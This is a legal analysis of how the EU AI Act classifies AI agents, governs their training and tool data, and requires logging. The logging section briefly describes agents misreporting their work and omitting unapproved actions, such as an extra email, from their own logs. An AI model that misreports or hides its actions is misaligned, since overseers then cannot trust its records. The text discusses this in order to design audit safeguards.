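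Small additions to the scheduler's tasks could end the exemption. If it reserves the best slots for the strongest CVs, or drops candidates who are slow to reply, it influences who gets the job. The exemption would also be hard to defend if the provider described the agent as a scheduler but connected it to a tool that can reject applications. An authority would certainly ask what the tool was for, even though access to it does not prove an intention to use it. Giving the agent only calendar and email tools avoids that question and makes the written assessment easier to believe.

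Suppose the software firm in the loan example splits its credit agent into three sub-agents. One fetches the applicant's debt records, one calculates how much the applicant can afford to repay, and one drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. Under the draft, the three count as one system because together they evaluate a person's creditworthiness, so the firm could not exempt the first by arguing that fetching records is only a preparatory task. They also profile the applicant by assessing his or her economic situation, which rules out an exemption anyway.

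The answer would be less certain if the firm added an agent to value the house offered as security. The Commission lists systems that assess only the collateral as outside point 5(b). But if the valuation feeds into the same recommendation, the rule on linked agents seems to bring the valuation agent within that point. The draft does not reconcile the exclusion with the rule. An agent that only explains the application form to customers would stay outside point 5(b), as long as it takes no part in the credit assessment.

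If the credit bureau's server returns plain payment records, it is a data source for the loan agent. If it returns a score that the bureau's own AI system has calculated, that system is also high-risk. The draft covers this arrangement, in which a credit agency produces scores and passes them to a lender that decides on the loan. The operator of a tool server can therefore have high-risk duties whether or not the agent that calls the server is high-risk.

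The remaining case is an agent at a cloud company that restarts servers when they stop responding. Point 2 covers it only if it is a safety component. For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft interprets this as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so helps to prevent physical harm to people or property. The draft excludes systems that optimise a network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets, and systems used solely for cybersecurity. The restart agent only keeps a service available, so it falls outside point 2. This holds even if a bad restart cuts off thousands of customers or destroys their data, because the draft disregards non-physical harm. If the company also put the agent in charge of the fire alarms in its data centre, point 2 would cover it under the draft.

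Even then, the system would be high-risk only if a member state had identified the cloud company as a critical entity under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the EU's law on the resilience of essential services. The provider may not know this, because the designation can be confidential. The Commission answers that providers can choose to meet the requirements anyway, and that customers that are critical entities can demand compliance without explaining why. This is workable, but it makes the classification depend on the customer's status, which fits poorly with a test based on the provider's intentions.

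The restart agent also shows a gap between the rule and its aim. According to recital 55 of the Act, point 2 exists because a failure of the systems it covers could endanger life and health on a large scale. A mistaken restart at a company that hosts hospital systems might create that danger, but the draft focuses mainly on what the agent is meant to protect and much less on the damage it can do when it goes wrong.

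### Is purpose the right test for an open-ended agent?

Critics can use that gap to argue that purpose is a poor test for agents in general. An open-ended agent has no fixed purpose when it leaves the provider, because the user supplies one with each request and the model then chooses the steps. The provider's sales material may reveal little about what the agent will do. An agent that can write to a hospital's live database is hazardous however the provider markets it. An engineer assessing the danger would look at the agent's permissions and at whether anyone could undo its actions.

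The Commission's rule on broad marketing reduces this problem but creates another. If every broadly marketed agent is high-risk, providers of general assistants must either meet the full requirements for uses that most of their customers will never try, or exclude all the Annex III uses in every document they publish. Many will probably choose the exclusion because it is much cheaper, and any customer who ignores it will then bear the legal risk.

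A test based on actions would have serious problems too. Providers must put most of the Act's safeguards in place before release, when they know what they are selling an agent for but not which calls it will make. The harm in an Annex III use is also rarely visible in the call itself. A list of dangerous functions would flag an agent that deletes files but miss one that consistently ranks women lower. An agent may reject an applicant just by sending a polite email, and to tell that email from a harmless one, an authority would have to consider the agent's purpose in sending it.

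The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses in Annex III every year and can add to it without new legislation, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas. The Commission could perhaps add agents that control access to a bank account, under essential services, but file deletion in general does not fit any of the areas.

The case for classifying agents by their intended purpose is strong when they help make decisions about people, the subject of most of Annex III. It is much weaker when they move money or delete data, because an agent's permissions are then a better guide to the possible harm. Companies that give agents permission to do these things will have to rely on other law, such as the rules on payments, network security and liability, and on voluntary safeguards.

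## Data governance for training data, test data and data returned by tools

Once a loan agent counts as high-risk, Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data its provider uses to develop it. The article covers training, validation and testing data, which Article 3 defines by their use. Developers use training data to fit the system's learnable parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings it does not learn, for example to stop it from memorising its training data. They use testing data for an independent check, before release, that the system performs as expected.

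A credit record can belong to any of these sets, depending on how the provider uses it. A record that a tool server returns to an agent during a real loan application is not part of any of them, and a different, much shorter rule applies to it.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10(2) requires data governance practices that suit the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act lists eight subjects that they must cover:

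- **(a)** Design choices, such as whether a credit model predicts one missed payment or a full default.
- **(b)** How the provider collected the data and where it came from. For personal data, this includes the original purpose of collection.
- **(c)** Preparation, including labelling, cleaning, updating and combining data.
- **(d)** Assumptions about what the data measures. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records do not show how rejected applicants would have behaved.
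- **(e)** Whether the necessary data is available, suitable and sufficient in quantity.
- **(f)** Possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.
- **(g)** Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.
- **(h)** Gaps and shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

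Deleting a sensitive column is rarely enough to satisfy points (f) and (g). A credit model that never receives an applicant's ethnic origin may still treat ethnic groups differently if it uses postcodes and those groups live in different districts.

Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Recital 67, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, applies these criteria to labels too. For example, if a bank recorded a disputed phone bill as a default, the label is wrong even if every other field is right. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider can meet the criteria with one data set or a combination of several.

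Under Article 10(4), the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. German loan records may be a poor basis for a model that assesses applicants in Portugal. For an agent, the functional setting presumably includes its tools. If the live server often returns records with missing fields, a provider that tests only with complete sample records has not tested the agent in its real setting.

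The Omnibus deleted paragraph 5, on sensitive data, and moved its content to Article 4a. For systems developed without training a model, such as an eligibility checker that programmers wrote entirely as fixed rules, paragraph 6 applies the practices and quality criteria only to the testing data.

### Why a representative test can still be too small

Suppose the software firm in the loan example tests a credit model on 2,000 people, 40 of whom belong to one ethnic minority. The model makes 4 errors among those 40, a rate of 10%. Among the other 1,960 people it makes 98 errors, a rate of 5%. The model seems to be wrong twice as often for the minority, but one fewer error would have lowered the group's rate to 7.5%, and one more would have raised it to 12.5%.

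A Wilson interval gives a range of underlying error rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. With an observed rate *p*, a sample of *n* people and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 40, the interval for the minority runs from about 4% to 23%, compared with about 4% to 6% for everyone else. The model's true error rate for the minority could therefore be slightly lower than for other applicants or more than four times as high. The test is only weak evidence of unfair treatment and no evidence of fair treatment.

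The sample may still be representative in the ordinary sense, since 40 people out of 2,000 is the right share if the minority makes up 2% of the bank's applicants. But Article 10 also requires the provider to assess whether it has enough data, and to use data with appropriate statistical properties for the groups concerned. The provider would find it hard to show that it met either requirement with a test that cannot distinguish a 4% error rate from a 23% one.

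A larger sample of the minority would narrow the interval. With 40 errors among 400 people, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the interval would be about 7% to 13%, entirely above the interval for other applicants. To find 400 members of the group in an ordinary sample, the firm would need about 20,000 people. Because Article 10(3) allows combinations of data sets, the firm could instead add 360 members of the group to the original test. It would then have to weight the results when calculating the overall error rate, because the minority would be over-represented.

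The firm should also measure wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals separately, because rejecting someone who would have repaid harms the applicant, while approving someone who defaults mainly costs the bank money. If only 30 of the original 40 people would have repaid, the rate of wrongful rejections is based on those 30 alone. The Act sets no minimum sample size, so the firm has to justify its choice. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must, when appropriate, describe the system's performance for specific groups. The bank needs the sample size or the interval to judge how reliable a group's figure is.

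### When sensitive data may be used to find bias

To run this test, the firm needs to know who belongs to the minority. Ethnic origin is one of the "special categories" of personal data, whose use the GDPR prohibits in principle. Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* lists the others: political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a firm can test for bias against women or young people under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

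Article 4a(1) lets the provider of a high-risk system process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases covered by Article 10(2). It must meet all six conditions:

- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- **(b)** Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider protects it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
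- **(c)** Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, under strict controls, and the provider documents that access.
- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f)** The provider's data protection records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

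Condition (a) may rule out some tests of agents that use real people's data. The firm could invent loan applications, change only the applicant's name, and see whether the agent's recommendation changes. If that test is enough to detect the bias, the firm does not need data on anyone's actual ethnic origin. Invented applications would be much less useful for finding a bias that comes from patterns in real credit histories.

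Condition (d) is hard to apply to an agent that runs on another company's model. If the firm includes an applicant's ethnic origin in the text it sends to the model, the company hosting the model receives that information, and a tool call may pass it on further. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes contractors that process data on a company's behalf, but Article 4a uses the broader phrase "other parties", so it is unclear whether such a host counts as one. The firm can avoid the question by giving the agent only the ordinary application files and matching its recommendations with the applicants' ethnic origin afterwards, on the firm's own computers.

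Condition (e) is written as if a bias is corrected only once. But a firm that switches to a new language model every few months needs to repeat the test each time, and it may already have had to delete the data.

Before the Omnibus, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on this exception. Article 4a(2) extends it, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It does not require any of them to test for bias. Recital 9, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that deployers' actions can also cause bias. If the bank connects the loan agent to a server with poor records on recent immigrants, it may create a bias that no test at the software firm would have revealed.

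### The data protection authorities' criticism

The Commission's original proposal for Article 4a was looser. It lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for the new cases. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle but wanted strict necessity throughout. They also wanted the exception to cover systems that are not high-risk only where the possible harm from bias was serious enough, with examples in a recital. They warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether the article created a duty to test.

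The legislators accepted much of this. The adopted text requires strict necessity in every case and rules out a duty under Article 4a(2). Recital 9 gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences. But the legislators did not add a separate test of seriousness. The exception covers any bias likely to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights", which a lender could probably say of most biases in credit decisions. Strict necessity and the six conditions are therefore the main limits on the exception. The EDPB and EDPS also note that all the GDPR's other conditions still apply and that data protection authorities are the first to supervise this processing.

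### When another company trained the model

The software firm built its agent on another company's language model and cannot inspect the data used to train that model. Article 10 can be read in at least three ways on what the firm must do about that data.

On a broad reading, the firm is responsible for the model's training data. Article 3 defines training data as data used to train "an AI system", whoever did the training, and the model's parameters are part of the agent. This reading would also prevent a provider from avoiding most of Article 10 by buying a model instead of training one. But the firm could not comply, because it has no access to the data. It is also hard to say what would make a vast collection of general text "sufficiently representative" for lending.

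On a narrow reading, the firm trains nothing, so Article 10(6) applies and only its testing data has to meet the criteria. This is easy to follow, but Article 10(6) fits hand-written rules much better than an agent whose every decision depends on a trained model. The narrow reading would also leave the model's training data, one likely source of the agent's biases, outside Article 10.

An intermediate reading relies on documentation. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a framework for checking compliance automatically, argues that an organisation deploying someone else's model usually neither controls the training data nor has to document it, and that it relies instead on the documents the model maker must supply under Article 53 and on a written agreement under Article 25(4). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an insurer, whose own compliance file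 cites the model maker's documents. If the model maker cannot supply them, the insurer should record a supply-chain problem. However, both works discuss deployers. The software firm is a provider and must itself meet Article 10, so collecting another company's documents is not enough.

The intermediate reading still fits the Act best. The amended Article 25(4) requires the agreement between a supplier and a provider to cover AI models, so that the provider can "fully comply". That requirement would make little sense if the provider had no responsibility for what it bought, or if it were expected to know everything already. On this view, the provider must apply Article 10 in full to any data it chooses itself, get what information it can about the model's data, record the gaps under Article 10(2)(h), and test for problems those gaps might hide.

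No court has ruled on the question. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, but no draft appears to be public as of early December, and the dataset standard is still under development.

### What documents and tests can show about the model

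The model maker's documents will probably not be detailed enough. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, but a summary of sources does not show how the model treats a loan applicant with a foreign name. Model makers must also give firms that build on their models a "good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises this duty as underspecified, because a model maker could report good performance across many tasks and add only general caveats. The Act gives firms that build on the model few procedures for demanding more information.

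Much therefore depends on the firm's own tests, which all three readings require. Testing data must provide an independent evaluation, but a language model may have been trained on a published set of credit cases and may partly reproduce the known answers. The firm doesn't know what was in the training data and so cannot rule this out. It would do better to use recent, unpublished cases.

If the firm fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains it further, on its own past loan files, it can no longer rely on Article 10(6), and Article 10 applies in full to those files. Fine-tuning does not usually make the firm a provider of the model, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the compute used for the original training, far more than most fine-tuning needs. Even above that threshold, the firm would only have to document its changes and the new training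 data. But the threshold concerns only the rules for general-purpose models. Fine-tuning that falls far below it can still give the loan agent a serious bias, which Article 10 requires the firm to look for.

### Data that a tool returns at run time

When the credit bureau's server returns an applicant's debt record, the agent uses it to produce a recommendation, but the model's parameters do not change. The record is therefore "input data", which Article 3(33) defines as the data that a system receives, or acquires itself, and uses to produce an output. Article 10 does not apply to it. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls input data must ensure, to the extent of that control, that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose.

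Article 26(4) omits two of the criteria in Article 10(3), freedom from errors and completeness. If the bureau returns the debts of another person with the same name, the record is the right kind of data but false. Article 26(4) does not clearly cover this mistake, although the GDPR's accuracy principle does. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that checks under Article 10 on systems using personal data have to draw on the GDPR. The argument is at least as strong for input data, because the AI Act has so few rules on it.

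The "sufficiently representative" standard also fits a data source as a whole better than it fits one person's record. If the bureau's database covers only loans taken out in one country, it will have little data on people who moved there recently, and an agent that treats an empty record as a bad sign will disadvantage them. The bank can check for this by comparing how often the server returns little or no data for different groups of applicants.

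The Act does not define control, but the words "to the extent" suggest that control is a matter of degree. The bank has full control over a server that returns its own account data. With the bureau's server, the bank may control which bureau it uses, which fields the agent requests, how old a record can be, and what happens when a field is blank, but it does not control what the bureau has recorded. An agent complicates this because the model chooses which calls to make. The bank still has control if it decides which tools are available, but much less if the software firm has fixed the list.

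### When the server's operator controls the data

Article 26(4) applies to deployers, so the bureau has no duty under it merely because it runs the server. If the bank cannot influence the contents of a record, nobody has a duty under Article 26(4) to check them. Data protection law requires the bureau to keep personal data accurate, but the software firm and the bank are responsible for the AI Act's remaining safeguards.

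The firm must make the agent as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, including those that arise from its interaction with other systems (Article 15(4)). Suppose the server returns a blank field both when an applicant has no debts and when it has found no record of the applicant. An agent that reads every blank as "no debts" will treat some applicants who have debts as having none. The firm could instead make the agent stop and ask for confirmation when it receives a blank. Deliberately false replies raise separate cybersecurity questions.

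Article 13 requires the firm, when appropriate, to include specifications for input data in the instructions for use. The firm could specify that a credit record must cover the last 24 months and be no more than 30 days old. The bank must follow the instructions, so it could not rely on the agent for applicants whose records fall short, even though it cannot correct those records itself. This requirement is probably the most useful one in the Act here, because it turns a vague standard into one that software can check on every call.

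### When stored replies become training data

The category of a reply changes if someone keeps it and uses it for something else:

| Use of the bureau's reply | Category | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assesses a real applicant | Input data | Article 26(4), for the bank to the extent of its control |
| The firm replays it to choose between versions of the agent | Validation data, if it is used to tune a trained system | Article 10 |
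| The firm replays it in the final test before release | Testing data | Article 10 |
| The firm uses it to fine-tune the model | Training data | Article 10 |

Stored replies make good test data because they contain the live server's gaps and inconsistencies. Using them for training is riskier. The bureau supplied each record for the bank's decision on one loan, and Article 10(2)(b) requires the firm's practices to address that original purpose. Under the GDPR, the firm would also need to show that it may use the records for training, and its contract with the bureau may forbid that use. Keeping personal data in logs also raises the question of how long it may be stored.

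If the stored replies came from a web search tool, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) may be a useful guide. This consultation draft covers private companies that collect web data to train generative AI. It recommends that they use reliable sources, record when they collected the data, and validate it before training. The collection date matters because a web page that an agent read in March may be out of date when the firm trains on it in October.

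Training on stored replies can also reinforce the agent's earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent recommends rejecting most applicants with short credit histories and the bank follows its advice. The bank will never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the next version's training data will contain no evidence that the rejections were wrong. Article 10(2)(f) mentions outputs that influence later inputs, and Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible in systems that continue to learn after release.

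An agent can create a similar loop without any training. It might write "possible repayment problems" in a customer's file through one tool, read the note a month later through another, and treat it as independent evidence. It is unclear whether this counts as continuing to learn, since only the file has changed. The firm should still test for the loop, using files that already contain the agent's notes. The bank can label those notes so that its staff and the agent don't mistake them for facts from another source.

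Retraining a released agent may also be a substantial modification, unless the firm planned for the change in the original conformity assessment. If the bank does the retraining itself, it may become the provider and have to comply with all of Article 10.

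## Logging: what must be recorded and for how long

If the loan agent recommends a rejection because of what the credit bureau's server returned, the agent's log may later be the bank's only evidence of that reply. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer.

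### Recording events and keeping the records

Article 12 sets a design requirement that the software firm must meet before it releases the agent. The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. This wording requires the system to be capable of logging, but doesn't expressly require deployers to keep logging switched on. The firm can add that requirement to the instructions for use, which the bank must follow. Under Article 13(3)(f), the instructions must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

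In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) each require a company to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the bank runs the agent on its own computers, it normally controls the logs. If the software firm hosts the agent, the firm controls them, and the bank may control only the copies it can export. The credit bureau has neither duty, because the loan agent does not generate the bureau's server log. The firm or the bank therefore needs a contract to get access to that log. The bureau's position could change if an authority treated the server as part of the AI system.

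Financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. Financial law therefore probably sets the bank's retention period, while the ordinary rule applies to the software firm, so the two may have to keep their copies of the same log until different dates.

Neither article specifies when the six months begin. A loan application can take weeks, so if a company counts from each log entry, it deletes the records of the first tool calls before the record of the recommendation they led to. Counting from the final decision avoids this.

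### What the logs are for

Under Article 12(2), the system must be able to record events relevant for three purposes:

- **(a)** Identifying situations that may lead to a substantial modification or to the system "presenting a risk", which means that it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable.
- **(b)** Facilitating post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs after release.
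- **(c)** Letting deployers monitor the system's operation, as Article 26(5) requires.

The bank needs to notice within hours that the bureau's server has started returning blank fields, while the software firm needs records it can compare across several banks over months. The firm's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start, to issue guidance and a template for such plans.

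The Act names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a railway station. Under Article 12(3), these systems must at least record:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

For all other high-risk systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. The biometric list is still a useful model, because it lets an investigator find out what the system compared, which source it compared it against, and who checked the result. In the loan example, the equivalent entries would be the debt record, the bureau's server and the loan officer.

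### What an agent's log should contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that an agent's audit trail must reconstruct a chain of decisions and actions, not just an output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by the chain of people and software whose authority it uses, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and the evidence of where the content that prompted the call came from. A log that serves Article 12(2) must also record what happened after the call.

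| Entry | Example for the loan agent | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model release, the firm's instructions to the model, the tool descriptions in force | Did the system change before the error? |
| Request | "Assess application 5031", and who sent it | Was the task within the intended purpose? |
| Tool and arguments | Debt lookup, with the applicant's name and date of birth | Did the agent ask about the right person? |
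| Permission used | The agent's account and the access the bank gave it | Was the agent allowed to make this call? |
| Reply | The debt figures, an error, or no answer | Did the mistake start at the server? |
| Actual effect | Letter delivered, with the server's delivery number | Did the action happen, and how often? |
| Human decision | The officer's identity, what the officer saw and decided, and when | Did a person decide, and on what basis? |

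Versions matter for purpose (a) because identifying a substantial modification requires knowing what the system was before and after it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If a server rewrites a tool's description, the agent's behaviour may change while the model's version number stays the same, so the log also needs the description or a reference to a stored copy.

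Some proposed log formats omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines one such format, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum fields include the action requested but not its arguments. A log with only those fields could show that the loan agent sent a letter, but not to whom.

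The log must also preserve the order of the calls. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading confidential records may be a leak. Failed and blocked calls belong in the sequence as well. If the log held only permitted calls, the bank would not see that the agent had first made five rejected attempts to open another customer's file.

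The log entry for a human decision needs to identify exactly what the person approved. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent sends an email after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. Company policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one. The click shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account.

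### Why the agent's own account is not enough

A model's summary of its work can be wrong, like any other model output. It may list a letter as sent when the server returned an error. The log of the host, the program around the model, is better evidence because ordinary code records each call when it is sent and each reply when it arrives.

Even an accurate host log covers only the agent's side of the connection. If the mail server's reply never arrives, the host records the same timeout whether the server never received the request, failed to carry it out, or sent the letter and then lost the connection.

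The agent or the team that runs it may also omit entries, and Zhao proves that no check of their log alone can rule this out. Suppose the log lists two emails, both of which a person approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so it cannot establish that a person approved every email. The proof assumes that the agent and its team may omit actions but never invent them. If they can also invent entries, the log is even weaker evidence.

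Proving a breach takes less. One unapproved email is enough, provided that the record of approvals is complete.

Technical protection against tampering does not solve the problem of omissions. A common method is the hash chain, which gives each entry a short fingerprint, or hash, that also depends on the entry before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ means that the program joins the two before calculating the new fingerprint. If someone changes an early entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But if the newest entries never reached the disk, the fingerprints of the remaining entries still match.

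Zhao cites Dai and colleagues' *Hearsay* (2026), which tested this weakness by injecting 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the difference is what one would expect from Zhao's argument.

Article 12 doesn't expressly require an outside record, but the software firm can build one into its product by sending every tool call through a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot alter. If the gateway is part of the AI system, its records are logs under Article 12, and Articles 19 and 26(6) apply to them. But the gateway can record only the messages, so the server's log is better evidence of what happened.

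### Matching the client's log with the server's

Suppose the agent uses an outside server to send an applicant letters about two loans. The client's log records three attempts that timed out, two to send the letter about loan A and then one to send the letter about loan B. The server's log records two deliveries to that applicant within a few seconds. The applicant may have received one letter about each loan, or the letter about loan A twice and nothing about loan B. Timestamps may not settle this, since the two companies' clocks can differ.

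A shared identifier makes it possible to match the client's log with the server's. The client creates a random number for each intended action and sends it with every attempt, and both sides record it. If an applicant was due one letter about loan A and another about loan B, but both recorded deliveries carry the number for loan A, the applicant never received the letter about loan B. The server can also use the number to recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. The number should not be a tax or customer number, because the mail company would then receive personal data it doesn't need.

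The calls for one loan application also need a common case number, because MCP no longer groups requests into sessions. The bank should use the same number wherever its loan officers record their decisions, which may be in software separate from the agent.

With these identifiers, the bank can check each log against the other. An entry found only in the agent's log suggests that the request never arrived or that the server's log is incomplete. An entry found only in the server's log may mean that the agent's log is incomplete or that someone else used the agent's account. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a mail gateway lists four emails and the agent's log only three. Nobody can tell who sent the fourth because the account is shared. Giving the agent its own account would remove that doubt.

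### What is public of the standards

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains a method for choosing which events to log. The provider starts from the hazardous situations it has identified, chooses a level of traceability, and then selects events for each of the purposes in Article 12(2). It must also keep reassessing the selection. Other clauses cover storage and retention, the protection of logs, and privacy. Judging by its table of contents, the draft has no separate clause on agents or tool calls.

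The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. A reply that never arrives or an approval that nobody gives can therefore be an event. The draft's examples include changed inputs from connected systems, which could cover what a tool server returns.

It defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log might meet that test by showing that the released version of the agent was assessing credit, as intended. It might still not show which debt record led to a particular rejection, which the bank and the applicant would usually need to know.

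The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". If the final standard requires log integrity in this sense, a hash chain alone will not be enough.

A provider will probably also need the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, because the European draft's reference to it makes some or all of its content binding on anyone who follows the draft. Zhao reports that the international standard has been at stage 50.20, the ballot on the final draft, since 28 August 2026. Little of its content is public. The European draft takes its definition of de-identification (removing the link between data and the person they describe) from the international standard, which therefore presumably deals with personal data in logs.

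### Record formats and tests from 2026

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format mainly for agents that write software. Each session has a log that lists events in order. A tool call produces one event before it runs and another with the result, and an identifier links the two. A signed statement links the sessions to their outcome, such as a change to a program or a resolved support case. An equivalent for the loan agent would link its sessions to the decision on an application.

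The format requires a log to record the name and version of the software around the model, but recording the model itself, the tool versions and the human reviewers is optional. A log can therefore follow the format and still lack several entries that Article 12(2) seems to call for. The signature exposes edits but does not prevent deletion. Kainan and Hershman do not report any tests of the system in operation.

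Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that allows or denies each tool call and saves every decision to a hash chain before it answers. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error. Shaw ran the service five times under each of 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage, and five times without a fault. After each run, a separate program compared the clients' own records with the chain. Across 155,946 requests, it found no delivered decision missing from the chain and none recorded twice.

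To check that this program could detect a loss, Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before writing them to disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, but every chain still passed verification.

The main tests also showed that a log needs an entry for the actual effect, because an "allowed" entry does not prove that the tool ran. The service recorded 287 decisions that the client never received. Another 4,548, or 3.6% of all decisions, arrived after the client's two-second limit, when the client might already have refused the call.

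Saving each decision first slows the service. On a laptop, it handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation. If a loan agent made 30 calls per application, the service could handle about two applications per second, so speed is unlikely to be a good reason for a bank not to save decisions first. Shaw describes a prototype by Beshane in which the difference was much larger. It handled 27,193 requests per second when it held records in memory and about 242 when it wrote each one to disk.

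Shaw's tests covered accidental faults but not a dishonest operator, and they assumed every call went through the service. By default, calls also run without a decision when the service is unavailable, so a customer has to select the stricter behaviour.

The IETF drafts that Shaw surveys differ on this choice. One requires a record before any high-risk action, while another recommends that tools that only observe an agent generally let it continue if the tools fail. Article 12 does not settle the matter. A loan agent can reasonably stop until its log works again, because an hour's delay rarely does serious harm. A local backup log would be better for a system that dispatches ambulances, because people could die if it stopped.

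### How much personal data belongs in the log

A log with all the entries in the table would contain the applicant's income, debts and letters, as well as the loan officer's decisions. A letter explaining missed payments might mention an illness. The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except for bias detection and regulatory sandboxes, so these limits still apply to ordinary logging.

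The duty to keep logs can justify storing some personal data, but it does not permit the bank to store everything. Article 12 does not list the fields the bank's system must log, so the bank cannot easily argue that the law obliges it to log a full letter. The software firm can record which purpose in Article 12(2) each field serves and remove fields that serve none. The biometric rule has a similar limit. It requires the system to log input data only when there is a match, so the log need not include the faces of everyone who walked past the camera.

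The loan agent's log could hold the values that affected the recommendation, such as total debt and number of missed payments, along with the bureau's record number. Storing only the record number would protect privacy better, but if the bureau later corrected the record, the bank could no longer show what the agent had received.

Replacing personal data with hashes is weaker protection than it seems. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and see which one matches. A random code works better if the bank keeps the list linking codes to applicants separately and restricts access to it.

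Hash chains can also make deletion difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The bank can keep personal data in a separate store and put only a hash of it in the chain, with a random value mixed in so that the data can't be guessed from the hash. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and the random value, and the chain can still be verified.

Data protection law also affects the six-month minimum. According to aai-institute's guidance on Article 26(6), if another law also sets a retention period, companies must keep logs for whichever period is longer. This works for financial rules that require longer storage, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "unless provided otherwise". The article applies those words "in particular" to data protection law, which mostly limits storage. The more natural reading is that another law can shorten the period as well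 as extend it. However, the GDPR's general principles don't set a specific retention period, so a company that deleted logs after three months on the basis of data minimisation alone would take a considerable risk.

### A complaint after eight months

Suppose the bank rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, after the Annex III rules have started to apply. On 10 September, another lender also rejects the applicant. The applicant then learns that the bureau may have supplied the debt records of someone with the same name, and complains.

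| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period under the AI Act | Available after eight months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Software firm, if it controls a copy | Appropriate period, at least six months | No, if the firm deleted it in July |
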